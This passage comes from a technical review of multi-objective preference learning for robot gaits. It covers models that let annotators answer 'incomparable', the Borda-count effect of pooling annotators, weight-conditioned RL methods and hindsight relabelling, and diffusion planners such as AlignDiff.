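For *d* dimensions, Cherukuri and Lala claim that the number of comparisons needed to get the weights within an error of ε grows as *d*/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many. They also give a lower bound of the same order. However, their proof of the upper bound only establishes *d*/ε⁴, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many. This is because the proof needs the error in the loss to be as small as ε², and the number of comparisons grows with the inverse square of that error. The *d*/ε² rate is normal for logistic regression and may well hold here, but proving it needs a different argument.

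The main test is a simulated thermostat that trades off energy against comfort, with simulated answers. The true weights were 0.3 for energy and 0.7 for comfort, and the average estimates were 0.232 and 0.768. Each estimate is off by only 0.068, but together these errors raise the value of a unit of comfort from 2.3 units of energy saving to 3.3.

The method repeats the regression on resampled data to get a range of weight vectors, then finds a policy for each. Ordinary logistic regression recovered the weights about as well, with a total error of 0.139 against 0.136 for this method, but gave only one policy. Cherukuri and Lala count the variety of policies as an advantage. But the simulated person had only one weight vector, so the range mostly reflects uncertainty about her weights. It is useful for showing that uncertainty, but it does not show the trade-offs that different people want.

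### Letting the viewer decline to choose

Drago and colleagues keep the single overall question but allow four answers: the first clip is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. They argue that an answer of "incomparable" is informative because it shows where the dimensions conflict, although the usual practice is to discard such pairs as mistakes. They cite experiments in which people deferred decisions more often when the options conflicted, and in which people who could defer chose more consistently than those who had to choose.

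Their model gives each answer a score *h*:

$$h_{\text{first}} = \tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_{\text{second}} = -\tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_{\text{equal}} = \alpha, \qquad h_{\text{incomparable}} = \kappa\sqrt{\sum_i (\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2} + \beta,$$

where δ̄ is the average of the leads. The probability of each answer is *e* to the power of its score, divided by the sum over all four answers. The square root measures how unevenly the leads are spread over the dimensions. The conflict sensitivity κ sets how strongly this unevenness counts, and α and β set the viewer's general readiness to call clips equal or incomparable. With one dimension, and the last two answers removed, the model becomes ordinary Bradley-Terry.

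With κ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0, the pair with leads of 1 and −1 has two preference scores of 0, because the leads sum to zero. The square root is √2, so the incomparable score is 1.41. The exponentials of the four scores are 1, 1, 1.65 and 4.11, which add up to 7.76, so the probability of an "incomparable" answer is 4.11/7.76, or 53%. The table gives this pair and three others.

| Lead on speed, human likeness | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
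|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| 1, −1 | 13% | 13% | 21% | 53% |
| 2, 2 | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| 1, 0 | 28% | 10% | 28% | 34% |

The model now separates the first two pairs, which one overall score could not do. But the last row is wrong: clip 1 dominates clip 2 because it is faster and just as human-like, yet "incomparable" is the most likely answer. This happens because the square root responds to any unevenness in the leads, even when none of them is negative.

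A smaller κ fixes this. Drago and colleagues show that with two dimensions, κ must be below about 0.71 to ensure that when one clip dominates the other, a preference for it is always more likely than an answer of "incomparable". With κ = 0.5, the probability of "incomparable" in the last row falls to 27%, below the 31% for "first better". For the conflicting pair it falls to 36%, but "incomparable" is still the most likely answer. With three dimensions, κ must be between about 0.31 and 0.61. With four or more, no value of κ both respects dominance and makes "incomparable" the most likely answer for every kind of severe conflict.

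This takes the viewer about as little effort as an overall judgement. She gives one answer per pair and no numbers, but someone has to tell her which dimensions to consider. The model also assumes that "incomparable" means the dimensions conflict, so if she gives that answer because a clip is blurry or the question confuses her, it will still count as a conflict.

### Why the loss cannot be convex

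If a loss is convex, any local minimum is a global minimum. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the difference between two clips' rewards. Drago and colleagues prove that with four answers and at least two dimensions, no model that meets three basic requirements has a loss that is convex in this difference. The model must make a preference the most likely answer when one clip is far better on every dimension, "equal" the most likely when the clips are equally good on every dimension, and "incomparable" the most likely when each clip is far better on at least one dimension.

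The proof starts from the assumption that a convex model exists. Along the line of pairs with leads (*x*, −*x*), the model's loss for the answer "incomparable" is then a convex curve. At both far ends, "incomparable" is the most likely of the four answers, so its probability is above one quarter and its loss approaches a finite value. A convex curve that starts to rise keeps rising without limit, so one that approaches a finite value in both directions must be flat. The probability of "incomparable" is therefore the same number *p* everywhere on the line.

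In the middle, where *x* = 0, "equal" must be likelier than *p*, so *p* is below one half. At the ends, "equal" must be less likely than *p*. By the same fact about convex curves, if the probability of "equal" approached anything above zero at one end, it could not have fallen between the middle and that end. It therefore drops to zero at both ends, where the two preferences share the remaining 1 − *p*. Since neither preference can reach *p*, and *p* is below one half, both stay above zero. Their losses are then finite at both ends, so their probabilities are also constant. Three of the four probabilities are now constant, so the probability of "equal" is too. It is zero at the ends and therefore zero everywhere, which contradicts the requirement that "equal" be the likeliest answer in the middle.

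In practice this may be less of a drawback than it seems, because most robot experiments use neural networks for the reward, and their losses are not convex in the network's parameters anyway. The result matters more for the error bounds, which Drago and colleagues prove for rewards linear in *k* known features.

Their first bound concerns the best possible fit to *N* comparisons. The gap between the true and the fitted answer probabilities, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, is at most of the order of

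$$d^{3/2}\,k\,/\sqrt{N},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Four times as many comparisons halve this bound, and going from two dimensions to three raises it by about 84%. The second bound covers a fit that has got stuck at a local optimum. It adds a term proportional to the share of pairs that viewers call incomparable, and more data does not reduce that term. "Incomparable" answers are therefore both the source of information about conflict and the reason the guarantee stops improving. For two dimensions, Drago and colleagues give a procedure that finds the global optimum whenever one exists and so avoids the extra term. For three they leave this open.

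### Which changes to the rewards preserve the Pareto front

Even a perfect fit to the answer probabilities may not recover the true rewards, but the remaining ambiguity is mild when each question is about a single dimension. Multiplying one dimension by a positive number, or adding a constant to all its returns, never changes which policy does better on it, so the Pareto front contains the same policies and only the meaning of the weights changes. Adding a constant to the reward at every step matters more if episodes differ in length, because it rewards or penalizes the robot for staying upright longer.

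The four-answer model leaves more undetermined because it depends on the leads only through their sum and spread. The answers identify the total score, but they identify the conflict between dimensions only up to an unknown factor *c*, the true conflict sensitivity divided by the value the engineer assumed.

With two dimensions, this factor changes what the weights mean. A weight of *w* on the learned speed score acts like a true weight of

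$$\tilde w = 0.5 + c\,(w - 0.5).$$

If *c* is 0.5, an owner who puts all the weight on speed gets the policy that a true weight of 0.75 would select. Every policy she can reach is still best for some true weights, but she cannot reach the extremes. If *c* is 2, the same request acts like a weight of 1.5 on speed and −0.5 on human likeness, so the agent earns reward for walking unnaturally. Drago and colleagues therefore recommend overestimating the sensitivity, which keeps *c* at or below 1. Only *c* = 1 preserves the whole set of policies that linear weights can select.

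The answers also do not show which learned dimension is which, so someone has to watch the robot to find out whether the first or the second control should be labelled "speed".

With three dimensions the ambiguity is much worse. Leads of (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2) both sum to 3 and have the same spread, so the model gives them identical answer probabilities, even though one clip dominates the other in the first case and neither does in the second. Infinitely many rotations of the reward vector fit the data equally well, and some of them change the Pareto front.

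The policy that is best under equal weights is always safe, because it depends only on the total and is therefore the same for every reward that fits the answers. Drago and colleagues show that, as long as *c* is at most 1, weights close enough to equal also give policies on the true front. For three dimensions, they also bound the error for weights further from equal. With *c* = 1 and all the weight on one learned dimension, no other policy can beat the selected one on every true dimension by more than a quarter of the largest range of any dimension. There is no comparable guarantee for four or more dimensions, so anyone who wants to steer a robot along many dimensions will probably have to ask about each one.

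### When annotators disagree

All four methods treat the answers as coming from one person, but most datasets pool answers from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) studies answers that depend on something the model does not observe, such as who is answering or which criterion they have in mind. According to Drago and colleagues, the paper shows that a single Bradley-Terry reward then implicitly ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

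The reason is visible in the loss. Let *p*ᵢⱼ be the share of annotators who prefer clip *i* to clip *j*, and suppose that every pair comes up equally often and each clip has its own free score *R*ᵢ. At the best fit,

$$\sum_{j\neq i} p_{ij} = \sum_{j\neq i} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_i-R_j)}} \quad\text{for every } i.$$

The left side is the clip's Borda count. The right side is larger for clips with higher scores, so ranking the clips by score or by Borda count gives the same order.

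Suppose 60 of 100 viewers like a fast gait best, a medium one second and a slow one last. The other 40 are unsteady on their feet, find the fast robot alarming, and rank the gaits in the opposite order. The fast gait beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The medium gait has 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 and the slow one has 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The fitted scores are about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. An agent trained on these scores walks fast, which is the worst outcome for 40 people, although nobody ranked the medium gait last.

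The Borda count can override a majority too. Suppose 55 viewers rank gait A above B and B above C, and 45 rank B above C and C above A. A majority prefers A to B, but every viewer prefers B to C, so B has a Borda count of 1.45 and A has 1.10. Without clips of C, A would have won, so the choice between two gaits can depend on which third gait is in the data.

Drago and colleagues describe one response, by Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2025), that treats each group's preferences as a separate dimension and learns a set of Pareto-optimal policies. In the example with 60 and 40 viewers, all three gaits would then be on the Pareto front, and choosing among them would be an explicit decision.

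Per-dimension questions help differently, because the two groups would probably agree on which gait is faster and disagree only about whether faster is better. The speed score would then be sound, and each person could set her own weights. This works less well for human likeness. If some viewers think a human gait is smooth and others think it is slightly irregular, the human-likeness score is itself a Borda count over two meanings of "human", which no choice of weights will separate.

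## Training one policy for every weight setting

Once every dimension has a score, ordinary reinforcement learning can search for a good policy for any one weight vector. But the owner may later choose a different vector, and there are infinitely many. An engineer can prepare by training a set of policies, each for a different trade-off, or a single weight-conditioned policy for the whole range.

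### A library of policies

The older approach is to keep a library of policies. In *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan and Tadepalli, 2005), the agent stores a finite set of policies, picks a suitable one for the current weights and keeps improving it. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) explains how the agent chooses. The agent records each policy's average return on every dimension. When the weights change, it computes the weighted total for each policy and resumes learning from the policy with the highest total.

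This works well if many weight vectors share a best policy. In Minecart, a test by Abels and colleagues, a cart collects two kinds of ore and burns fuel. The default version divides the range of weights into only seven regions with different best policies. Other tasks need far more policies. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) uses a branching tree whose fruits contain different mixtures of six nutrients. Every fruit is the best choice under some weights, so a tree of depth seven needs 128 policies.

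An engineer who doesn't know the regions beforehand might train a policy for each point on a grid of weights. With steps of 0.1, three dimensions give 66 weight vectors and six give 3,003. Each vector needs its own training run and stored network, although policies for neighbouring weights have to learn much the same gait.

Each policy in the library can specialise, whereas a weight-conditioned network has to fit every trade-off into one set of parameters, which can make it perform worse on each one. In three games, de las Heras Molins and colleagues found that an ordinary agent trained on a fixed reward tended to reach better outcomes than a weight-conditioned agent, though the weight-conditioned agent offered a wider range of outcomes.

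### When the weights keep changing

Abels and colleagues compared the two approaches on Minecart with weights that changed during training. They measured regret, the gap between the best possible weighted return and the agent's. The weights jumped to new values every 50,000 steps in one test and moved steadily in the other, reaching a new random target every ten episodes.

| Agent | Regret with rare jumps | Regret with steady change |
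|---|---|---|
| One network that never receives the weights | 0.324 | 0.398 |
| Library of networks | 0.255 | 0.718 |
| One weight-conditioned network | 0.253 | 0.222 |

When the weights changed steadily, the library of policies did worse than a network that never received the weights. No policy in the library trained for long enough to estimate its own returns accurately, and the agent used those estimates to decide which policies to keep. It therefore discarded good new policies and kept old ones whose returns it overestimated.

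If the weight-conditioned network trains only on the current weights, it starts to forget how to behave under earlier ones. Abels and colleagues therefore updated it twice on each piece of experience, once for the current weights and once for a randomly chosen earlier weight vector. Without the second update, regret under rare, abrupt changes in the weights rose from 0.253 to 0.347.

The agent also needs varied past experience. After it has long been trained to put speed first, its memory contains almost nothing useful for learning a lifelike gait. Abels and colleagues added a second memory that keeps whole episodes with widely differing returns. This cut regret under rare jumps to 0.180 for the conditioned network and 0.191 for the library. By the last 250,000 steps the two were about level, at 0.068 and 0.063, so a library can catch up if the weights stay fixed for long enough.

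### Multi-objective PPO step by step

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a widely used algorithm that collects a batch of experience and then changes the policy by a limited amount. Terekhov and Gulcehre (2024), in *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to weight-conditioned policies:

1. *Sample the weights.* The algorithm draws a weight vector **w** at random, with all vectors equally likely, and keeps it fixed for a stretch of behaviour.
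2. *Act.* The policy receives the state and **w** and chooses actions. The algorithm records the reward vectors.
3. *Estimate a value for each dimension.* A second network, the critic, predicts the remaining return on each dimension. Subtracting its prediction from the observed return gives the advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected.
4. *Weight the advantages.* The algorithm divides each advantage by the typical spread of returns on that dimension, multiplies it by the weight and adds up the results.
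5. *Update.* Actions with a positive total become more probable under **w**, and actions with a negative total less probable. The critic also adjusts its predictions towards the observed returns.

In symbols, if *G*ᵢ is the observed remaining return on dimension *i*, *V*ᵢ the critic's prediction and σᵢ the spread, the combined advantage is

$$\hat A = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{G_i - V_i(s,\mathbf{w})}{\sigma_i}.$$

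Suppose the robot takes a long stride. The critic predicted remaining returns of 20 for speed and 6 for human likeness, and the robot got 24 and 5, so the advantages are 4 and −1. Dividing them by their spreads of 4 and 0.5 gives 1 and −2. At a speed weight of 0.8, the weighted sum is 0.4, so long strides become more likely. At equal weights it is −0.5, so they become less likely.

The update itself maximises

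$$\min\big(\rho \hat A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big),$$

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. If ε is 0.2, the policy gains nothing from making a good action more than 20% likelier before it collects new experience. The limit matters because the advantages describe the old policy and become misleading as the new one moves away from it.

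Dividing by the spread keeps a dimension with large values from dominating the others, but it also changes what the weights mean. In the example, equal weights make one unit of human likeness worth eight units of speed. Without the division, the total at equal weights would have been 1.5, and long strides would have become more likely. The spreads change as the robot improves, so the same weights can represent a different trade-off later in training.

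Drawing all weight vectors with equal probability also gives the agent little practice at serving an owner who cares about almost nothing but speed. With *K* dimensions, the chance that speed gets a weight above 0.9 is 0.1 to the power of *K* − 1, which is 10% for two dimensions, 1% for three and 0.001% for six. Terekhov and Gulcehre saw a few poor policies near the edge of the weight range even in a simple submarine game with two dimensions.

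They also tried several ways of feeding the weights into the network. On Minecart, the best method was to process the state separately for each dimension and blend the results according to the weights. On a simulated robot arm with four targets, the best method was to encode the state and the weights separately and multiply the two. All 12 configurations they tried collapsed when the fixed bonus for random behaviour was too small, so they made the policy's randomness follow a planned schedule instead.

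PPO can make only a few passes over each batch before discarding it. Walking for a long time at a speed weight of 0.8 teaches the agent about a weight of 0.3 only as far as the network generalises.

### Envelope Q-learning

Q-learning can reuse old experience. It estimates the return from taking an action now and acting well afterwards. When the return has several dimensions, this estimate is a vector, **Q**(*s*, *a*, **w**), where **w** identifies the policy the agent follows after the action.

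Suppose a robot has just taken a step that earned rewards of (1, 1) for speed and human likeness. It can now take a long stride or a short one. It has mostly practised with a speed weight of 0.8, so its estimates for a weight of 0.3 are still poor:

| Policy followed afterwards | Long stride | Short stride |
|---|---|---|
| For speed weight 0.8 | (10, 2) | (6, 7) |
| For speed weight 0.3 | (4, 3) | (3, 4) |

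Now update the estimate for a speed weight of 0.3. The usual method, scalarised Q-learning, looks only at the bottom row. The long stride is worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.3 and the short one 3.7, so it uses (3, 4). With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the step just taken is

$$(1,1) + 0.9 \times (3,4) = (3.7,\; 4.6).$$

Envelope Q-learning, which Yang and colleagues introduced, searches both rows but still judges every entry by the weights 0.3 and 0.7. The top row scores 4.4 for the long stride and 6.7 for the short one, so the new target is

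$$(1,1) + 0.9 \times (6,7) = (6.4,\; 7.3).$$

If the current estimate is (4, 4) and each update moves it a tenth of the way to the target, it becomes (4.24, 4.33). The usual method would have left it at (3.97, 4.06). Practice at one weight setting has improved the estimate for another. The general rule is

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*, \mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a,\,\mathbf{w}'} \; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s', a, \mathbf{w}').$$

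The danger is that a mistake spreads in the same way. If (6, 7) is too optimistic, the error now affects both settings.

The algorithm cannot search all possible weights, so it searches a random sample. It also learns from each stored step under many randomly drawn weight vectors. This is valid because each step records only the state, the action, the reward vector and the next state, none of which depends on what the owner asked for.

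Yang and colleagues compared their algorithm with scalarised Q-learning. On a fruit-tree task of depth six, their algorithm scored 0.987 against 0.914, on a measure that rises as the agent finds more of the best fruits and makes fewer poor choices. In a version of Super Mario with five objectives, its average utility was roughly double that of scalarised Q-learning (321 against 163), although results varied a lot between runs.

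They also tested whether the trained agent could infer weights it hadn't been given. It received only a single reward and searched for the weights that earned the most. When the hidden goal was protein alone, it put a weight of 0.96 on protein after 15 episodes. Super Mario was harder, and after 100 episodes the largest inferred weight was on the correct dimension for three of the five hidden goals. When the goal was to eliminate enemies, the agent put more weight on collecting coins.

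Terekhov and Gulcehre later compared envelope Q-learning with multi-objective PPO, and which method did better depended on the measure. On Minecart, the best version of PPO had the larger hypervolume (133 against 105), but envelope Q-learning had the higher average utility (0.34 against 0.27). PPO's policies could act randomly during testing, which helped them cover more of the Pareto front. Envelope Q-learning sometimes collapsed late in training, so its figures come from its best point in training, while PPO's come from the end.

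### Generalised policy improvement

The agent can also use the table of estimates when it chooses an action. Under generalised policy improvement, it scores every action under every stored policy by the current weights, and takes the action with the highest score:

$$a = \arg\max_a \max_{\mathbf{w}'\in\mathcal{M}} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w}'),$$

where 𝓜 is the list of stored weight vectors. In the example, the owner wants a speed weight of 0.3. The policy trained for 0.8 would take the long stride, which is worth 4.4 to her. The policy trained for 0.3 would take the short one and carry on badly, for 3.7. The agent instead takes the short stride and can then continue as the first policy would, for 6.7. Neither policy would have done this by itself.

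If the estimates are accurate, the resulting policy is at least as good as the best single policy on the list, and it can be better because the agent chooses again at every step. The method can also combine features of libraries and weight-conditioned policies. GPI-PD, by Alegre and colleagues (2023), keeps a list of weight vectors and one critic that takes them as input, so it can choose among policies, as a library does, without a separate network for each.

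### Later weight-conditioned agents

Much recent work keeps the single conditioned policy and changes how it is trained. To address the sudden switches between policies that linear weights cause, CAPQL, by Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), adds a bonus for random behaviour to the reward, which makes the best outcome change continuously with the weights. It draws its training weights from a cone around equal weights, so it trains less on extreme weights.

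De las Heras Molins and colleagues place two 2025 systems in the same line of work. AMOR, a character controller by Alegre and colleagues, draws a new weight vector for each training episode. *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning*, whose first author is a different Yang, also trains a conditioned policy and checks how closely the direction of the returns matches the direction of the weights.

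A trained conditioned policy can also be used as part of a larger system. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) freezes such a policy and trains a second network to set its preference weights from the current state, with long-term survival as the only reward. In the paper's exploration game, the second network may give more weight to energy at first and to achievement once there is no more energy to collect. It can select only behaviours that the frozen policy already has, so gaps in that policy's coverage limit the whole system.

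### Relabelling with the achieved trade-off

Envelope Q-learning reuses each step under random weights. An alternative is to choose weights that match what the agent did. This idea comes from hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017 for agents that must reach a goal. If a robot aims for the door and ends up at the window, the algorithm relabels the attempt as a successful trip to the window. This works because any place the robot reaches could have been its goal.

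With preferences, the algorithm replaces the requested weights with the proportions of the rewards achieved. Rewards of 3 for speed and 1 for human likeness become weights of 0.75 and 0.25. These can differ from the requested weights even when the agent acts perfectly. For example, policy A from earlier has returns of (10, 0), and policy C has (0, 10). Under linear weights, a perfect agent uses A for every speed weight above 0.5 and C for every speed weight below it. Relabelling changes all the higher speed weights to 1 and all the lower ones to 0, so the agent trains only at the two extremes.

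Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much damage relabelling does. They ran CAPQL, GPI-PD and two hybrids of them on nine simulated control tasks with two or three dimensions, giving 36 combinations of algorithm and task. Most combinations had 16 training runs with relabelling and 16 without. The effect size is the difference in average final utility between the two groups of runs, divided by the spread between runs.

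Relabelling hurt performance in 19 settings, improved it in one and had no clear effect in the other 16. The worst effect was −4.03, for GPI-PD on a running robot called halfcheetah. The improvement was +1.03, for GPI-PD on the four-legged ant, where utility rose from 108 to 124. Relabelling made all four algorithms do worse on the one-legged hopper with three dimensions.

These figures exclude the effect of a separate fault in the standard relabelling formula. Weights cannot be negative, so the formula sets negative rewards to zero before it computes the proportions. Energy use normally counts as a negative reward. If the robot gets 3 for speed and −2 for energy, the relabelled weights are 1 and 0, however little energy it used. On four tasks with negative rewards like this, 86% to 100% of the relabelled vectors had all their weight on one dimension or equal weight on every dimension.

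Bonin and colleagues fixed this by rescaling each dimension between its lowest and highest values. If speed ranges from 0 to 5 and energy from −10 to 0, the rewards of 3 and −2 become 0.6 and 0.8, and the weights become 0.43 and 0.57. On the two-dimension ant under CAPQL, the fix changed the effect from −1.41 to +0.04. On halfcheetah it reduced the harm from −1.80 to −0.63. On the two-dimension hopper, where the fault rarely arose, the effect worsened from −2.01 to −3.48.

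### Why coverage collapses

A hopper often falls within a few dozen steps, so it behaves in much the same way whatever it was asked to do. Relabelling then records that behaviour as what was requested. As a result, the critic trains repeatedly on a narrow range of weights and becomes less accurate elsewhere. Bonin and colleagues call this preference coverage collapse.

They ruled out several other causes. Less noisy estimates of the achieved trade-off recovered only 7% of the loss on the two-dimension hopper. Falling made the harm on hopper much worse, but halfcheetah episodes never end early and halfcheetah still had the largest loss. Relabelling did not give the critic harder targets either. The critic's prediction errors got smaller in 34 of the 36 settings, as it was learning a narrow range of requests well.

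The strongest evidence comes from varying the share of relabelled experience. On the two-dimension hopper under CAPQL, relabelling half of the experience did no harm. The effect was −0.49 when three quarters was relabelled and −3.48 when all of it was, so keeping a minority of the original requests was enough to preserve most of the coverage.

To measure the collapse, they compute the abandoned preference mass, which is the share of weight vectors at which utility falls below 90% of what the same algorithm achieves without relabelling. Suppose an agent trained without relabelling has utilities of 10, 8, 6, 8 and 10 at five weight settings, and one trained with it has 10, 7.5, 5, 4 and 3. The last three are below 90% of the corresponding utilities without relabelling, so the abandoned preference mass is 60%.

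In the harmed settings, the agent abandoned an average of 69% of the weights. Across settings, the share abandoned had a correlation of −0.73 with the effect of relabelling, so the effect tended to be worse where the agent abandoned more. The number of distinct trade-offs the agent offered had a correlation of only 0.40 with the effect, because an agent can offer varied behaviours that are all poor. Bonin and colleagues acknowledge that part of the stronger correlation is built in, because both quantities come from the same utilities. The two-dimension hopper under CAPQL abandoned 100% of the weights, so it did not serve even one corner of the weight space well.

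### Mixing the requested and achieved weights

The repair is to move each request only part of the way towards the achieved trade-off:

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{used}} = 0.75\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{requested}} + 0.25\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{achieved}}.$$

If the owner asked for weights of (0.2, 0.8) and the robot achieved (1, 0), the agent trains on (0.4, 0.6). Even if every episode achieves (1, 0), the speed weights used in training range from 0.25 to 1, whereas full relabelling would set them all to 1.

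With a coefficient of 0.25 in every setting, mixing restored 16 of the 19 harmed settings to about their original performance. The harm in the other three had been small. The average abandoned share in the harmed settings fell from 69% to 6%. On the ant under GPI-PD, the benefit grew from +1.03 to +2.42. Of the 16 settings that relabelling had not clearly affected, mixing harmed one, a car climbing a hill under GPI-PD, with an effect of −0.66.

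To check this explanation, Bonin and colleagues tried rejecting relabelled experience with large prediction errors, which should help if bad labels are the problem. Rejection recovered only 62% of the loss on halfcheetah and swimmer under GPI-PD, while mixing recovered 87% and 117%.

In most of the settings that relabelling harmed, then, mixing mainly undoes damage that an engineer could have avoided by not relabelling. Random weights like those in envelope Q-learning look safer. Bonin and colleagues tried uniform relabelling with CAPQL on the two-dimension hopper and swimmer, and saw no clear effect in either. The ant result is the best reason to pursue mixing further, since mixing beat both full relabelling and none there. Bonin and colleagues have not tested mixing with more than three dimensions or with agents that choose from a fixed list of actions.

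Other methods try to prevent collapse through the training objective. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) use the smooth Chebyshev rule, under which similar weights have similar best outcomes, and derive an update that exploits this. D³PO, by Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), adds a penalty when the agent's responses to different weights become too alike. According to Bonin and colleagues, nobody has tested whether D³PO still prevents collapse under relabelling with achieved trade-offs.

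## Planning with a diffusion model that takes behaviour targets

A diffusion planner lets an owner directly request levels of behaviour, such as a medium pace and an upright torso, which she cannot do with weights. It learns from recordings of robots moving, then generates short plans that resemble the recordings and have the qualities she asked for.

Diffusion models first became popular for generating images. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, a system that uses them for planning. *Diffusion Model for Planning* (Ubukata, Li and Tei, 2024), a review of 41 papers, lists Diffuser as the first of its kind.

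### Generating a plan from noise

Diffuser treats a recorded trajectory as a table with one column per time step. Each column holds the robot's state and its action at that step. Training takes a recorded table *x*₀, picks a noise level *t* at random, draws a random number ε for every entry and mixes the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\xi_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1-\xi_t}\;\epsilon.$$

The number ξ falls from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level to nearly 0 at the highest. A neural network predicts ε from the noisy table and the noise level. The loss is the squared error of that prediction.

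Suppose one entry is a torso height of 1.0 metre, ξ is 0.64 and the noise drawn is 0.5. The noisy entry is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. If the network predicts the noise correctly, the height can be recovered as (1.1 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 1.0. The network can't determine the noise from 1.1 alone, so it has to use the other entries. The torso's height doesn't change abruptly from one instant to the next, and it has to fit the angles of the legs. To predict the noise well, the network must therefore learn how the robot moves.

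To make a plan, the sampler starts from a table of pure noise. It predicts the noise, uses that prediction to estimate the clean table, adds back slightly less noise than before and repeats. After every pass, it overwrites the first state with the robot's actual state so that the plan starts there. The robot carries out the first action of the finished plan, then the whole process repeats from the new state.

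Many older planners predict one step at a time, so small errors build up over a long plan. Diffuser generates all the steps together. Each pass only makes neighbouring steps consistent, but many passes make the whole plan coherent. This also lets it join familiar pieces in new ways. For example, it could produce V-shaped paths after training only on straight ones.

### Guiding the plan towards a request

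Without guidance, the sampler produces plans typical of the recordings. Janner and colleagues train a second network to predict a plan's return, and at each pass they shift the plan in the direction that raises the prediction. The same planner can then be used with a new reward, or with several at once by adding their gradients. Adding gradients amounts to maximising a sum of rewards, so it has the same limits as linear weights.

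Ho and Salimans removed the need for a second network in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). One network learns to predict the noise both with a request and without one, because training sometimes replaces the request with a blank. In the form that AlignDiff uses, the sampler combines the two predictions as

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_{\text{with request}} - w\,\epsilon_{\text{without}},$$

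where *w* is the guidance scale. Suppose the owner wants a low torso, and for the entry above the network predicts noise of 0.8 with her request and 0.5 without. At a scale of 1.5 the result is 2.5 × 0.8 − 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. More noise in the noisy value of 1.1 means a lower clean height. The three estimates imply heights of 0.78 metres with the request, 1.0 without it and 0.44 with guidance. Guidance takes the change that the request makes to the prediction and goes further in the same direction.

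Too large a scale gives impossible values. At a scale of 4, the noise estimate is 2.0 and the implied height is −0.13 metres, which puts the torso under the floor. Later passes can correct some of this error, but not reliably. Dong and colleagues found that larger scales make the robot switch behaviour faster, but the plans are less dependable and the robot may be unable to carry them out. They chose a scale of 1.5 for every robot.

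Ajay, Du and colleagues had already used this kind of guidance for planning in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (2022). Their Decision Diffuser takes a high return as the request. They define the scale differently, as the number that multiplies the whole difference between the two predictions, so the same three numbers give 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.95. A scale of 1.5 in AlignDiff corresponds to 2.5 in Decision Diffuser.

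Decision Diffuser also plans only the states, because torques change too abruptly for a diffusion model to reproduce them well. A separate network infers the action that leads from each state to the next. On three sets of hopper recordings, adding guidance alone to Diffuser improved the score on two but lowered it from 96.8 to 76.5 on the third. Decision Diffuser, which adds both guidance and the action network, beat Diffuser on all three.

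The model can combine requests by adding up their separate effects on the noise prediction. Ajay and colleagues trained it on a four-legged robot's bounding and pacing gaits, then asked for both at once. A classifier labelled the robot's motion as one gait 60% of the time and the other 38.5%. The robot alternated between the gaits rather than blending them, which would poorly serve someone who wants a gait that is both fast and lifelike.

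### How AlignDiff learns the attributes

AlignDiff, which Dong and colleagues released in 2023 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, replaces the requested return with target strengths. It needs no reward, but it does need recordings, which came from policies trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. For the two-legged walker, they trained 32 policies with randomly chosen target speeds and heights, then recorded 3.2 million steps. They made similar recordings of the one-legged hopper and a three-dimensional humanoid.

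For each robot, crowd workers supplied 4,000 labels. A worker watched two clips of about three seconds each and said, for each attribute, which clip showed more of it or whether they were equal. Some of the answers could be checked against the simulator. Workers' answers about the walker's speed matched the simulator's data 86% of the time, or 97% excluding pairs they had called equal. Dong and colleagues also had three workers label the same 100 pairs to measure how often people agreed with each other. All three gave the same answer on humanness for 72% of the pairs, compared with 77% to 84% for the other attributes.

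Workers were told to mark a robot down on humanness for falling, shaking or standing unsteadily. This is reasonable, but it means the humanness score partly measures whether the robot stays on its feet.

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then learns from these answers to score trajectories. It reads a sequence of states and outputs one strength per attribute, and it is trained with the comparison loss for separate dimensions. It has to read whole trajectories because a single instant cannot show a limp or the length of a stride. Dong and colleagues average the outputs of three such networks and rescale the result so that the lowest and highest strengths in the recordings become 0 and 1. A target strength of 1 for speed therefore means the fastest walk in the recordings, which may be much slower than the fastest possible walk.

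After training on 3,200 labels, this strength model was tested on 800 others and correctly predicted 92% of the answers about speed, 88% of those about humanness and 82% of those about leg preference. With only 800 training labels, its accuracy hardly changed on the other attributes but fell to 79% on humanness, the most abstract attribute, which therefore needs the most human effort to label.

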